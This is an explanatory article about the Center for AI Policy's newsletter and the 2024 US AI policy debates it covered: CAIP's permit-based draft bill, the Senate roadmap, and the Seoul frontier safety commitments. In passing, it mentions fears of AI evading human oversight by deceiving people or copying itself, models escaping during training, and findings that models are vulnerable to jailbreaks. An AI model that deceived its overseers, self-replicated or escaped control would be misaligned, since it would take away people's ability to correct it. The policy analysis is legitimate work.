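# The Center for AI Policy's AI Policy Weekly, April to June 2024

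## The newsletter and the group that published it

*AI Policy Weekly* was a free email newsletter on artificial intelligence and the United States government. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a nonpartisan advocacy group in Washington, D.C., published it from December 2023 until the group ran out of money in 2025. In the spring of 2024, three stories dominated AI policy: a Senate working group published a policy roadmap, 16 companies made safety promises at a summit in Seoul, and senior safety researchers left OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. CAIP was promoting its own draft bill at the time, so it was taking part in the debate its newsletter covered.

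### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) began in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics. It made its first professional hires that winter, lost much of the original team soon afterward, and had five or fewer full-time employees for most of its first year. Jason Green-Lowe, one of the early hires, joined as legislative director and later ran the group. CAIP's page *Jason Green-Lowe* lists a Harvard law degree and more than a decade as a product safety litigator and a compliance counselor for nonprofits.

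In an appeal to donors in May 2025, Green-Lowe described CAIP's mission as directly convincing Congress to pass strong AI safety legislation. By "strong" he meant laws that would change developers' incentives enough to make them less likely to build or release extremely dangerous models. The dangers he had in mind were biological weapons, an "intelligence explosion" (AI systems rapidly building better AI systems), and a gradual disempowerment of people as machines take over more work and more decisions. Most AI products add little to any of these dangers, so CAIP wanted rules only for the most advanced general-purpose systems and the chips they run on. It first published its model legislation, a complete draft bill for lawmakers to take up, in April 2024. The group did not ask for a halt to AI development. In Green-Lowe's experience, congressional staff responded to talk of a ban with blank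 stares and quickly ended the meeting.

Green-Lowe argued for concentrating on Congress because it seldom repeals its own statutes. By contrast, a new president can cancel an executive order, as President Trump did with President Biden's 2023 order on AI. Congress can override a state law, and a company can drop a voluntary promise. The strategy's weakness is that Congress may do nothing for years, which Green-Lowe accepted. He wanted to have a finished plan and sympathetic congressional offices in place when an accident or scandal made lawmakers want to act.

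In practice, this meant lobbying. By Green-Lowe's count, CAIP held 406 congressional meetings in under two years. It also held panels, happy hours and demonstrations of AI risks, and endorsed about a dozen bills by other people, most of them far milder than its own. In October 2024, Jeremy B. White and Lara Korte of Politico described CAIP as "a nonprofit with ties to the effective altruism movement", a description CAIP reprinted on its site. Effective altruists try to work out where money and careers do the most good, and many of the movement's donors fund work on AI risk.

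### Author, form and readers

Jakub Kraus founded the newsletter and wrote most of it. His contributor page on Lawfare, a site about law and national security, credits him with the newsletter and with CAIP's podcast of expert interviews. Each issue had three stories and ended with a quotation of the week. The first issues were called *3-Shot Learning*, which looks like a pun on "few-shot learning", the machine-learning term for learning a task from a handful of examples.

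The standing introduction described the three developments as "curated specifically for U.S. AI policy professionals". That means congressional staff, agency officials, think-tank researchers and lobbyists, who already know the legislative process and want a short summary of the week's events. Green-Lowe put the audience at a little over 2,000 followers. Reletter's *AI Policy Weekly*, a newsletter directory entry, lists 78 posts, which is consistent with 77 numbered issues and a short farewell. If issues came out weekly from December 2023, those from April to June 2024 would be roughly #17 to #30.

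An advocacy group's newsletter can be accurate and still choose its stories differently from a news outlet. News editors consider whether a story is important or new, but CAIP also had a reason to favor stories that made advanced AI look powerful and Congress look slow, because both supported its bill. Readers could therefore trust the newsletter's facts without knowing how much it had left out. Kraus, who wrote the newsletter, also took part in the group's campaign, joining Green-Lowe to speak for CAIP in The Bayesian Conspiracy's *The Center for AI Policy talks government regulation*, a podcast episode about their work on the government.

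CAIP also published its opinions outside the newsletter. Green-Lowe's page lists fourteen pieces from April to June 2024, including comments to agencies, press releases and op-eds. Some have blunt titles, such as "The Senate's AI Roadmap to Nowhere" (May 16) and "OpenAI Safety Team's Departure is a Fire Alarm" (May 20). The newsletter's headlines were usually much plainer. Issue #75, from 2025, opened with a U.S. Copyright Office report on AI training, and #74 opened with the Trump administration's budget request.

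### Issue #77 as an example

Searches found no issue from April to June 2024 that would open, so the last numbered issue, *AI Policy Weekly #77* (2025), has to serve as the example of Kraus's work. In it, Kraus announced that CAIP was closing and replaced the usual three stories with three trends from the newsletter's lifetime, which he said captured the core beliefs behind the group's view of AI. CAIP's opinions are probably more explicit there than in a normal issue.

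In the first part, Kraus listed 32 things AI could do, most of which he dated to the previous three years. AI systems could solve International Math Olympiad problems at the level of a silver medalist, learn to translate into Kalamang (a language with fewer than 200 speakers) from a single prompt, and predict how proteins, DNA and small molecules fit together. They could also preserve Darth Vader's voice and book a table at a restaurant. Kraus did not rank the abilities or mention what the systems got wrong. He followed the list with one sentence of advice, that policymakers have to start by understanding what AI can do now and where it is heading. A staffer who reads the whole list will find it harder to think of AI as just a chatbot.

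In the second part, on hardware, he explained more. In 2012 researchers trained one of the world's best AI models on two chips. By 2025 the top models needed tens of thousands. Kraus gave two reasons why computing power matters so much. A model improves when developers use more computation to process more data, and engineers with more computation can also run more experiments, which lead them to cheaper ways of training. After that he turned to money and electricity:

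- Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, took in $39.1 billion from data centers in its latest quarter, against $3.3 billion just over three years earlier, nearly a twelvefold rise.
- Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned more than $300 billion of capital spending in 2025, with a focus on AI.
- Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projected that data centers would use between 6.7% and 12% of U.S. electricity by 2028.

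This is useful background for readers who are new to the question of why chip exports are a policy issue. But Kraus closed it by predicting that AI's "sci-fi capabilities will only continue to advance", and treated the spending figures as proof, although they show only what investors expected.

The third part, on Congress, shows CAIP's full program. Kraus began with what had passed since December 2023: defense authorization and spending bills, a law to speed up nuclear power, an exemption from environmental review for some chip factories, an aviation law, the forced sale or ban of TikTok, and a law against nonconsensual intimate images. As he described them, none requires a developer to test a powerful model before releasing it. He covered the Senate roadmap and a 273-page House report in a single sentence. He then turned to eight bills that had not passed, all endorsed by CAIP, including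 protection for AI whistleblowers and a requirement that exported AI chips report their location. CAIP's own draft followed, and he finished by urging Congress to pass the bipartisan bills without delay.

Much of the issue's persuasive force comes from its order. Each part opens with facts that a reader can check and closes with a line of opinion, and by the third part the opinion is a list of bills. Kraus told readers openly which bills CAIP had endorsed and which draft was its own. He included no opposing arguments, such as why a senator might have voted against one of the eight bills or what it would cost a company to comply. The same issue announced that CAIP analyst Claudia Wilson had just estimated what the model legislation would cost government and industry, but Kraus gave no figure from her estimate.

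Kraus took the closing quotation from issue #4. It came from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, the company CAIP criticized most often. Shortly after OpenAI reinstated him, Altman wrote on his personal blog, "Incentives are superpowers; set them carefully." Kraus used the line to support CAIP's belief that the most powerful AI companies need better incentives not to cause a catastrophe.

### The Remote Access Security Act

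The best evidence that other professionals used the newsletter is a correction that opened the May 24, 2024 issue of Transformer, another weekly briefing on AI policy. Transformer had reported the week before that the Remote Access Security Act would "expand export controls to cloud computing services". In fact the bill would only give the President and the Commerce Department the authority to do so, and Transformer referred readers to "CAIP's excellent newsletter" for the details.

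American export controls begin with a statute in which Congress gives the executive branch power over a type of transaction. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office in the Commerce Department, then writes the rules on which goods, destinations and buyers require a license. BIS has used that power to keep the most advanced AI chips from being shipped to China. But a Chinese company can also rent time over the internet on the same chips in a data center outside China. *Remote Access Bill Passes House*, a note from the law firm Akin, says that the government has authority over the export of the chips but not over foreigners' remote access to them.

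The bill would let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decide later whether to restrict chip rentals, how far, and with what exceptions. After the president signed it, a Chinese company could keep renting chips unless BIS wrote a rule that covered that company. For a congressional office deciding how to vote, this is different from a bill that restricts the industry directly.

CAIP was well placed to catch the mistake. Its *Comment on the Commerce Department's Proposed Cloud Computing Rules* (2024) records that the group advised the department on May 1, 2024, about a separate proposal to make cloud companies identify their customers and report foreign ones who train very large models. CAIP also had a sympathetic reader in Transformer's writer, who had just opened a formerly private briefing to the public with a declared focus on AI safety. The mistake was in the first public issue.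 One friendly correction is weak evidence of wide influence, but it shows that a competitor publicly acknowledged that the newsletter was more exact than its own reporting on a point of law.

People still make this easy mistake. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), an endorsement from an advocacy group, says that because of the bill foreign adversaries "can no longer reach" controlled technology. The law firm Latham & Watkins is more careful in *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), which describes an expansion of the bureau's authority and refers to a gap that many people "perceive". *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), likewise says that present controls "do not clearly reach" rented computing, and warns that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure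 too narrowly.

That uncertainty has turned out to matter. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) noted that it still needed Senate approval and the President's signature. On November 15, 2026, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced an interim final rule against getting around the chip restrictions through data centers in third countries, in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The announcement did not mention the bill, which suggests that BIS relied on powers it believed it already had. McQue's NPR report, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026), said that the rule closes the loophole through which Chinese companies had been using advanced chips. The agency thus imposed the restriction two and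 a half years after Transformer's writer had read it into the bill in 2024.

### How it ended

CAIP raised money easily in 2024, when the newsletter's spring issues came out. Green-Lowe recalled donors writing six-figure checks after a half-hour video call, and said his real difficulty was finding people to hire. A year later CAIP had ten employees, monthly costs of about $133,000 and roughly $150,000 in the bank. Three major funders of AI safety work, Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund, had turned it down, as had several others. Green-Lowe gave CAIP thirty days to find new donors, but it did not find enough.

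Green-Lowe developed his explanation across *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025), a series of seven posts that began with the appeal. He argued that without paid advocates, good policy ideas lose to opposition and inertia. Yet he estimated that the field had three researchers for every advocate, a ratio he called backwards. He blamed the funders for this. He said that most of their staff were academic researchers, who undervalued political work, and that their procedures for judging applications were much too informal by the standards of mainstream philanthropy. He recommended that they hire grantmakers with experience of politics and of ordinary foundations.

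Green-Lowe is the main source for what the funders thought. Some told him that other groups looked more promising, some that politics no longer seemed a good route to AI safety, and some that third parties had advised against CAIP. In a reply to a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, he added that donors did eventually call other organizations more cost-effective, but "couldn't or wouldn't say" which effects those organizations achieved more cheaply, or how anyone had measured them.

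Readers of the appeal disagreed about how much to infer from the refusals. One warned of adverse selection, arguing that when every large funder has passed on a group, a small donor should suspect that the funders know something the donor doesn't, and that funders have good reasons not to criticize groups publicly. Others who had worked with CAIP called its staff highly competent and well connected, and one reader gave $10,000 after thinking about it overnight. The warning is plausible, but it depends on private information that nobody produced. Green-Lowe's diagnosis is also open to doubt, because he offered it while asking for money for his own group and could point to only modest results. Three congressional offices had accepted CAIP's edits to their bills, but none of those bills became law.

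Kraus wrote in issue #77 that he hoped to keep publishing similar analysis under his own name. About a month later, subscribers received a final post that described CAIP's operations as paused, left open a possible revival, and recommended another newsletter, *The Output*. Kraus later wrote about AI for Lawfare, then became an associate editor at the Center for AI Safety, a separate organization with a similar name.

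## Congress in April and May: CAIP's draft bill and the Senate roadmap

CAIP published a complete bill five weeks before the Senate's AI working group published its roadmap, and it judged the roadmap against that bill. The bill would have required developers to get federal permits for the most capable AI systems. The senators recommended more research money and asked Senate committees to consider what rules the country might need.

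### The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act

CAIP announced the Act in a press release on April 9, 2024. A CAIP page dated March 11 had already linked the Act to part of an action plan by Gladstone AI, which had consulted more than 45 government offices, nonprofits and AI labs. On *Model Legislation* (2024), the web page for the draft, CAIP invited congressional offices to use all or part of the text.

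Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, went through the draft section by section in *RTFB*. The draft sorts AI systems into four tiers. The first dividing line is 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in the final training run. Above that line, a system's tier depends on what it can do.

| Tier | Systems | Developer's duties |
|---|---|---|
| Low concern | Fewer than 10²⁴ operations | None |
| Medium concern | At least 10²⁴ operations, but not in a higher tier | Register the training plan, test monthly, and stop and report if the system scores 80% on any listed benchmark |
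| High concern | Systems with a capability that could pose major security risks, or at or near the frontier | Get separate permits for hardware, training, holding the model's weights, and deployment |
| Extremely high concern | To be defined within 12 months | Follow deployment rules due within 30 months |

A model's weights are the numbers that store what it has learned. Anyone who has them can run the model. Zvi, who supports regulation of this kind, thought the 10²⁴ threshold was too low.

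A new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, would run the system. The president would appoint its head, subject to Senate confirmation. Senior officials could not own AI stocks or have worked at a frontier lab in the previous three years, and they could not lobby for three years after leaving.

To get a training permit, a developer would have to state the maximum capabilities it intended, explain why those were safe, and offer a theory predicting how they would develop. It would also need a plan for what to do if the prediction failed, up to halting the run, and protection against the model escaping during training. For deployment, it would have to supply evidence that the system was "robustly aligned", meaning it would reliably act as its developers intended, and a plan to monitor the system and shut it down. Officials would also weigh whether the system could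 help with biological weapons, copy itself, or speed up AI research.

Officials would score each application, partly on the applicant's reputation and resources. A panel of three, drawn at random from officials called "AI Judges", would decide within 60 days. A company that lost could appeal to a board and then to a court. Zvi worried most about the scoring, because a company could spend a fortune on a model without knowing what would get it approved, and officials could favor insiders or punish a developer they disliked. He wanted more of the criteria written as fixed requirements.

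The draft would impose a duty of care and strict liability on developers, so an injured person would not have to prove negligence, and courts could add punitive damages. A developer could not argue in its defense that nobody could have foreseen the system's misbehavior, or that the model was open source. Training a model after the agency had refused a permit would be a felony, and according to Zvi, felonies under the draft carried prison terms of 10 to 25 years.

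The president could declare an AI emergency for up to a year, or longer with Congress's consent. During an emergency, the government could suspend permits, seize model weights, limit access to hardware, or order a general moratorium.

CAIP's drafters also tried to protect the agency from the courts. Under the "major questions doctrine", the Supreme Court sometimes strikes down a rule because it doubts that Congress meant to give an agency power over something so important. The draft therefore states that Congress does mean to delegate this power. This became more pressing on June 28, 2024, when the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference, the practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. CAIP said that day that Congress would have to delegate authority expressly if it wanted to create an AI safety regulator.

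### Chilson's criticism and CAIP's reply

Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, wrote the best-known attack on the bill, *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, for the libertarian magazine Reason. He called the bill "shocking in its authoritarianism" and noted that it had no sponsor in Congress. Green-Lowe replied in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that the article was "deeply misleading". They disagreed about specific provisions, and neither was right about all of them.

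Chilson wrote that the agency would govern systems "from weather forecasting to weapons". Green-Lowe answered that the bill explicitly exempts weather models. According to Zvi, the bill lists weather forecasting among the uses that qualify for a fast-track form of less than two pages. The form is a light burden, but a developer who has to file it is not exempt. Developers of weather models below the computing threshold would have no duties.

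Chilson made a stronger case about open-source AI, saying that projects would have to verify and track their users. Green-Lowe called this false, and pointed out that open-source projects would pay no application fees and that regulators would have to treat them fairly. Neither point addresses tracking. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot trace who uses them or shut the model down. Zvi counted five of eight deployment criteria that an open model would fail outright. He concluded that a high-concern model with open weights would have to be illegal, and thought this was the right result. CAIP's text instead required officials to weigh the risks and benefits of openness and make no automatic decisions, which left the agency to resolve the conflict.

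The two also gave different time limits for the emergency powers. Chilson wrote that the agency's administrator could shut down the whole frontier industry for six months on his own authority. Green-Lowe said the powers would lapse after two months unless the president approved them. The letter did not mention that a presidential emergency could last a year.

Chilson also claimed that the bill exempted the administrator from the Congressional Review Act, the law that lets Congress overturn new regulations. The clause that Zvi quotes is narrower. It let the agency skip the usual waiting period for an urgent rule, but Congress could still vote the rule down. A second clause, which is harder to defend, let the agency reissue a rule that Congress had rejected after changing one important threshold or consequence by 20%. Zvi called this "shenanigans" and wanted it removed.

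Green-Lowe left several of Chilson's objections unanswered, including the complaint that the agency would be funded by its own fees and fines, giving it a reason to impose more of them. That incentive is a serious problem for an agency with so much discretion. Zvi also showed the draft to an acquaintance who works on political causes unrelated to AI, who called it "a very good v1" but thought that creating a new agency would be a serious mistake when an existing one could do the work.

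Senators were already considering similar ideas. On April 18 CAIP welcomed the bipartisan Future of AI Innovation Act, and on April 30 it discussed the bill in a memo alongside a framework from Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King. Reed's office presented the framework as a way to stop foreign adversaries and criminals from using frontier models to cause widespread harm. CAIP called both a step forward but said they would give the work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes voluntary standards and, in CAIP's view, had no interest in becoming a regulator.

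### What the senators proposed

The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group consisted of Democrats Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, and Martin Heinrich, and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. After three briefings for senators in the summer of 2023, the group held nine "AI Insight Forums" that fall with more than 150 experts. DLA Piper's *Senate unveils long-anticipated AI roadmap* (2024) describes the forums as closed-door sessions. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates attended the first, along with the president of the AFL-CIO, the main American labor federation. Later forums covered subjects such as jobs, elections, copyright and national security, and one was about guarding against AI risks.

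The result was *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), published on May 15. Its most specific request was that federal spending on non-defense AI innovation reach at least $32 billion a year "as soon as possible", a figure the senators took from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. They asked the Senate Appropriations Committee to prepare emergency funding to close the gap, and suggested uses for it, including university computing and NIST's new AI Safety Institute.

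DLA Piper counted five endorsed bills. The roadmap names six, with varying degrees of support:

- The CREATE AI Act would give researchers access to computing power through a National AI Research Resource. The senators called for passing it.
- The Future of AI Innovation Act and the AI Grand Challenges Act served as models for prize competitions.
- The Workforce Data for Analyzing and Tracking Automation Act would have the government measure automation's effect on jobs.
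- The Small Business Technological Advancement Act would let small firms spend certain federal loans on software.
- One section of a bill numbered S. 3050 would order a study of gaps in financial regulation.

None of these provisions, as the senators described them, would make a developer test a frontier model before release. On severe risks, they encouraged companies to test their systems in detail and "not to release AI systems that cannot meet industry standards". They attached no penalty. They then encouraged "the relevant committees" to:

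- "consider" rules based on what AI systems can do, which would also protect proprietary information and allow continued innovation
- "support" standard methods for risk testing, auditing and security
- "investigate" what follows from releasing models openly or keeping them closed
- "develop an analytical framework" for deciding when to require evaluation before deployment
- "explore" whether companies and the government need a center for sharing information about AI risks
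- "develop legislation" to advance research on those risks

The senators asked committees to develop a policy framework for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, after defining the term better and estimating how likely and how dangerous AGI was. They also wanted a framework for deciding "when, or if" to put export controls on powerful AI systems.

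### "The roadmap has no destination"

CAIP responded the next day with *The Senate's AI Roadmap to Nowhere* (2024). Green-Lowe said that after a year of listening sessions, Senate leaders had produced no draft legislation and had "merely urged Congress to 'analyze' AI risks". He said the country had a roadmap, "but the roadmap has no destination". He offered CAIP's bill as the alternative and quoted Schumer's statement from a year earlier that the approach to AI "must be fast-moving".

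The quotation marks around "analyze" are misleading, because the senators never used that word to instruct committees. They also backed some concrete legislation, calling for passage of the CREATE AI Act and supporting a strong federal privacy law, so Green-Lowe's description doesn't fit the whole document. But it is fair on the dangers that concerned CAIP. In the risk section, the only legislation the senators told committees to develop would promote research. They asked for a way to decide when requiring testing before release might be justified, while CAIP had already written such a requirement. Their request for money specified an amount and named a committee, but their requests about severe risks did neither.

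Kraus was milder a year later. His one sentence on the roadmap in issue #77 contained no criticism.

Many others also criticized the roadmap. Gabby Miller and Justin Hendrix collected the early responses for Tech Policy Press in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (2024). Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, said the long list of proposals was "no substitute for enforceable law". Civil society groups published their own "shadow report" in response. Fortune (2024) wrote that senators had "punted" on regulation.

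Supporters often liked the absence of rules. In *Senate's AI Roadmap Released*, Reason complained about the spending but welcomed the fact that the senators, unlike the European Union, had imposed no new constraints. In *Policy Highlights, Week of May 13, 2024*, Makaryan (2024) reported that Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank whose director had taken part in the forum on privacy and liability, issued a statement on why the roadmap helped set America on the right course. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, who had attended the first forum, also praised the roadmap. Computing researchers stood to gain from the proposed funding, but CRA was cautious in *Bipartisan Group of Senators Release Legislative Roadmap Report on Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2024). It called the roadmap a good development with "debatable" impact and wanted legislation to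 follow.

The senators wrote that AI does not fit within the jurisdiction of any single committee, so they had set out to complement the committees' work and identify areas of consensus. Young called the roadmap the most comprehensive bipartisan recommendations on AI that Congress had ever issued, in a statement carried by Ripon Advance's *Young, Rounds release AI policy roadmap*. Working through the committees had some merit, because members who have helped write a bill are more likely to defend it, and a text imposed by four senators could have started a fight over jurisdiction. But Schumer, as majority leader, largely controlled which bills reached the Senate floor. He could have promised time for a vote on a risk bill or set the committees a deadline, but the roadmap contains neither.

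### What Congress did next

*Senate Leadership Releases Sweeping AI Policy Agenda Calling for $32 Billion* (2024), from the law firm Mintz, described a comprehensive AI law as unlikely. DLA Piper, another law firm, thought narrower bills might advance after the November election.

The Senate Rules Committee approved three bills on AI in elections the week the roadmap came out. On July 31, the Senate Commerce Committee advanced four AI bills that CAIP called a "landmark package". In November, CAIP publicized a letter in which twelve organizations urged Congress to pass AI legislation before the end of the year.

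When the newsletter closed in 2025, however, Kraus counted the CREATE AI Act among the bills that had never passed, and his list of new laws included none of the other five bills in the roadmap. The closest thing to a success was the Take It Down Act, against nonconsensual intimate images, a subject on which the senators had supported "consideration of legislation". The senators had also wanted to fund the AI Safety Institute, and CAIP urged Congress in November 2024 to authorize it by law. The Trump administration instead turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with more emphasis on promoting innovation, as R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) records.

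In the House, a bipartisan task force published its own recommendations in December 2024. CAIP called the report a landmark but added that "more work will be needed to develop appropriate laws". Three weeks later, CAIP published an op-ed in The Hill titled "How Congress dropped the ball on AI safety".

CAIP also changed what it asked for. In its 2025 Action Plan, it conceded that support for the model legislation "will take time" and offered congressional offices three smaller measures: whistleblower protection, cybersecurity, and safety planning by frontier developers. In April 2025 it released a revised bill, the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, which Kraus summarized as independent verification, security requirements for hardware, and a dedicated federal oversight body. The bill kept the new regulator, which some sympathetic readers had doubted most.

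This record supports CAIP's prediction better than its explanation. The roadmap did not lead to a law on severe AI risks by 2025, though not for lack of drafted text. CAIP had supplied a full bill in 2024 and another in 2025, and members of Congress had written milder ones that also failed. Those bills lacked enough support from the people who decide what comes to a vote. If Schumer had put his name to a bill, it might have done better.

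Congress's biggest AI fight of 2025 was over whether to stop states from regulating AI. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* recounts that Senator Marsha Blackburn made a deal with Senator Ted Cruz on a moratorium on state AI rules, then backed out within a day or so, which killed the plan. In 2026 Blackburn proposed a federal framework, which the Free State Foundation (2026), a free-market think tank, considered more consequential than Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to pause data center construction. Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* reports that she later negotiated with the White House over a package that would trade protections for children and against deepfakes for some limits on state AI laws.

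In 2026, the White House briefly seemed to be moving toward something like CAIP's permits. Officials were meeting technology companies about Mythos, an Anthropic model, and other systems that could threaten cybersecurity. Encode, an AI policy advocacy group, described news reports that an executive order might require government testing and approval before release. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, compared the idea to the approval of "an FDA drug". The order President Trump signed was much weaker. Transformer reported in *The best AI bill yet may not get far* that it set up a voluntary framework for evaluating frontier models and giving the government early access.

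The bill in that headline is the Great American AI Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. They released it as a discussion draft to collect comments before formally introducing a bill. At 269 pages, it is far more developed than the Senate roadmap. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, an online commentary based on a week of reading every page with the help of an AI model, said it appears to be "the best-drafted federal AI bill to date". Public Citizen, a consumer group, called it a "disastrous proposal" that large technology companies were celebrating. Its policy counsel J.B. Branch objected that the draft does nothing about algorithmic discrimination or consumer fraud, according to Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*. A month after releasing the draft,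 the two representatives were still taking comments through a public inbox and had not introduced the bill.

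## The AI Seoul Summit and the companies' safety commitments

Six days after the senators published their roadmap, 16 AI companies promised to do voluntarily some of what CAIP wanted Congress to require. They would test their most capable models for severe risks, set a limit on acceptable risk in advance, and hold back any model whose risks they could not keep below that limit. The British and South Korean governments announced the promises on May 21, 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit.

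Britain had started the series of summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Jackson (2024), in *AI Seoul Summit*, counted 20 governments at the second one, along with the European Commission, the United Nations, academics and the large AI companies. Four documents came out of the two days:

- In the Seoul Declaration, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union affirmed their "common dedication" to international cooperation on AI. The writer of Transformer called it "pretty generic".
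- In a ministerial statement, 27 countries and the EU named particular dangers, including AI that helps non-state groups get chemical or biological weapons and AI that evades human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself. China joined the discussions but did not sign.
- In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the same ten countries and the EU backed closer cooperation on safety research. They planned a network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models.
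- In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, companies made promises of their own.

### What the companies promised

The 16 companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. OpenAI signed a week after it lost the leaders of its long-term safety team. Zhipu is Chinese. In *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the British government called it "a world first" to have signatories from the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe.

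The full text, which the archive AGORA reprints as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered clauses. The companies agreed to:

- I: assess a model's risks throughout its life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training
- II: set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, explain how they chose them, and monitor how close each model comes
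- III: explain how they will keep risks within the thresholds, for example by changing a model's behavior or protecting unreleased weights from theft
- IV: set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold and, "in the extreme", not develop or deploy it at all
- V: keep investing in better tests, thresholds and safeguards
- VI: assign people and resources inside the company to carry all this out
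- VII: tell the public how they are doing it, except where that would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit, and share the fuller details with trusted actors such as their home governments
- VIII: explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in judging the risks and the company's compliance

By the next summit, in France in February 2025, each company also had to publish a safety framework showing how it had met these commitments. This promise is the easiest to check because anyone can see whether a company has published its framework.

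Other parts of the commitments are looser. A company could change its approach later if it explained the change publicly. The commitments cover only "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company whose models lag behind could argue that it has nothing to assess. The text sets no penalty for breaking a promise, and no outside body has the job of looking for breaches.

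### How a threshold would work

At the end of 2025, Anthropic's policy set a threshold for models that could significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds" (roughly, a science degree) make or obtain biological weapons. OpenAI and Microsoft each set a "High" threshold at roughly the same level. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, collected these definitions in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

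Under clause IV, the company cannot release this model as it is. It might train the model to refuse such requests, add filters that block dangerous answers, and tighten security around the weights. It could then release the model if it judged that the remaining risk was below its threshold. If no safeguard could get the risk that low, it would have to hold the model back.

A model might be no use to a novice but help a biologist with a doctorate produce a known pathogen. Microsoft's framework rates this as only a medium risk. The model would not reach OpenAI's High level, which concerns novices, or its Critical level, which concerns new kinds of weapon or a model that can do all the engineering without people. OpenAI could therefore release it without the safeguards that a High rating triggers. That would be consistent with the Seoul text, which lets each company set its own thresholds.

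The company also chooses what to compare the model with. OpenAI measures a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. If a company instead used the chatbots already on sale as its baseline, it could find that each new model adds only a little danger and that none ever reaches its threshold.

In the week of the summit, the UK's AI Safety Institute reported that every language model it had tested was still "highly vulnerable" to basic jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. A company that relied on its model's refusals alone would have underestimated the remaining risk. CAIP's draft bill would have had a federal panel judge whether safeguards work, but the Seoul commitments leave that judgment to the company that wants to sell the model.

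### CAIP and the safety institutes

Kraus did not mention Seoul in issue #77. CAIP did publish its views on the government side of the same effort, the safety institutes.

On April 1, 2024, seven weeks before the summit, the United States and Britain signed a memorandum on AI safety. According to the UK government's summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), their two institutes intended to develop a shared approach to testing, carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, and explore exchanging staff.

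CAIP's *Statement on the April 2024 US-UK AI Safety Agreement* (2024) called the memorandum "groundbreaking" and "historic". Green-Lowe said governments had a responsibility to ensure rigorous safety testing before deployment. The memorandum did not ensure this, since it gave neither institute the power to delay a release. CAIP was much kinder to this agreement than to the Senate roadmap six weeks later, although both consisted mostly of intentions. One likely reason is that the institutes were new and CAIP wanted them to grow. In September 2024 it complained that the United States had committed far less money to its institute than other countries had to theirs.

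The network first met in the United States in November 2024. A month earlier, CAIP had published advice for the meeting, urging the institutes to "reclaim safety as the focus of international conversations on AI". The delegates pledged $11 million for research on safeguards against fraud and nonconsensual deepfakes, and ran a joint test of a model in several languages. These problems are real, but far removed from the biological weapons and runaway AI research that CAIP was founded to prevent. CAIP still praised the meeting in *CAIP Celebrates the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), but devoted more of the piece to two speeches that supported its own case. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had warned of possible human extinction. Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei had said that testing must be mandatory because otherwise nobody could verify that companies were following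 their own policies.

### The argument over voluntary promises

Amodei's company had signed the Seoul commitments, and he was conceding the main objection to them. Right after the summit, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #36* had stated that objection in its headline, "Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient". Former OpenAI board members Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley argued in The Economist around the same time that AI companies could not be trusted to govern themselves. A company that delays a model to make it safer gives up revenue, and its competitors may not delay theirs.

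There was already evidence for this view. Four major developers had agreed at Bletchley Park to let government testers examine their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of the four had still not given the UK institute that access by late April 2024. When Computer Weekly asked the British government whether voluntary commitments were enough and when it would push for mandatory ones, the government replied that the agreements "speak for themselves".

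Most supporters of the commitments did not claim they were sufficient. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, called them an important step but said regulation would have to accompany them. In May 2024 no country had a working law on frontier models, and few companies had written down what they would do about a dangerous one. Critics can quote a published framework when a company breaks it, and legislators can copy its text.

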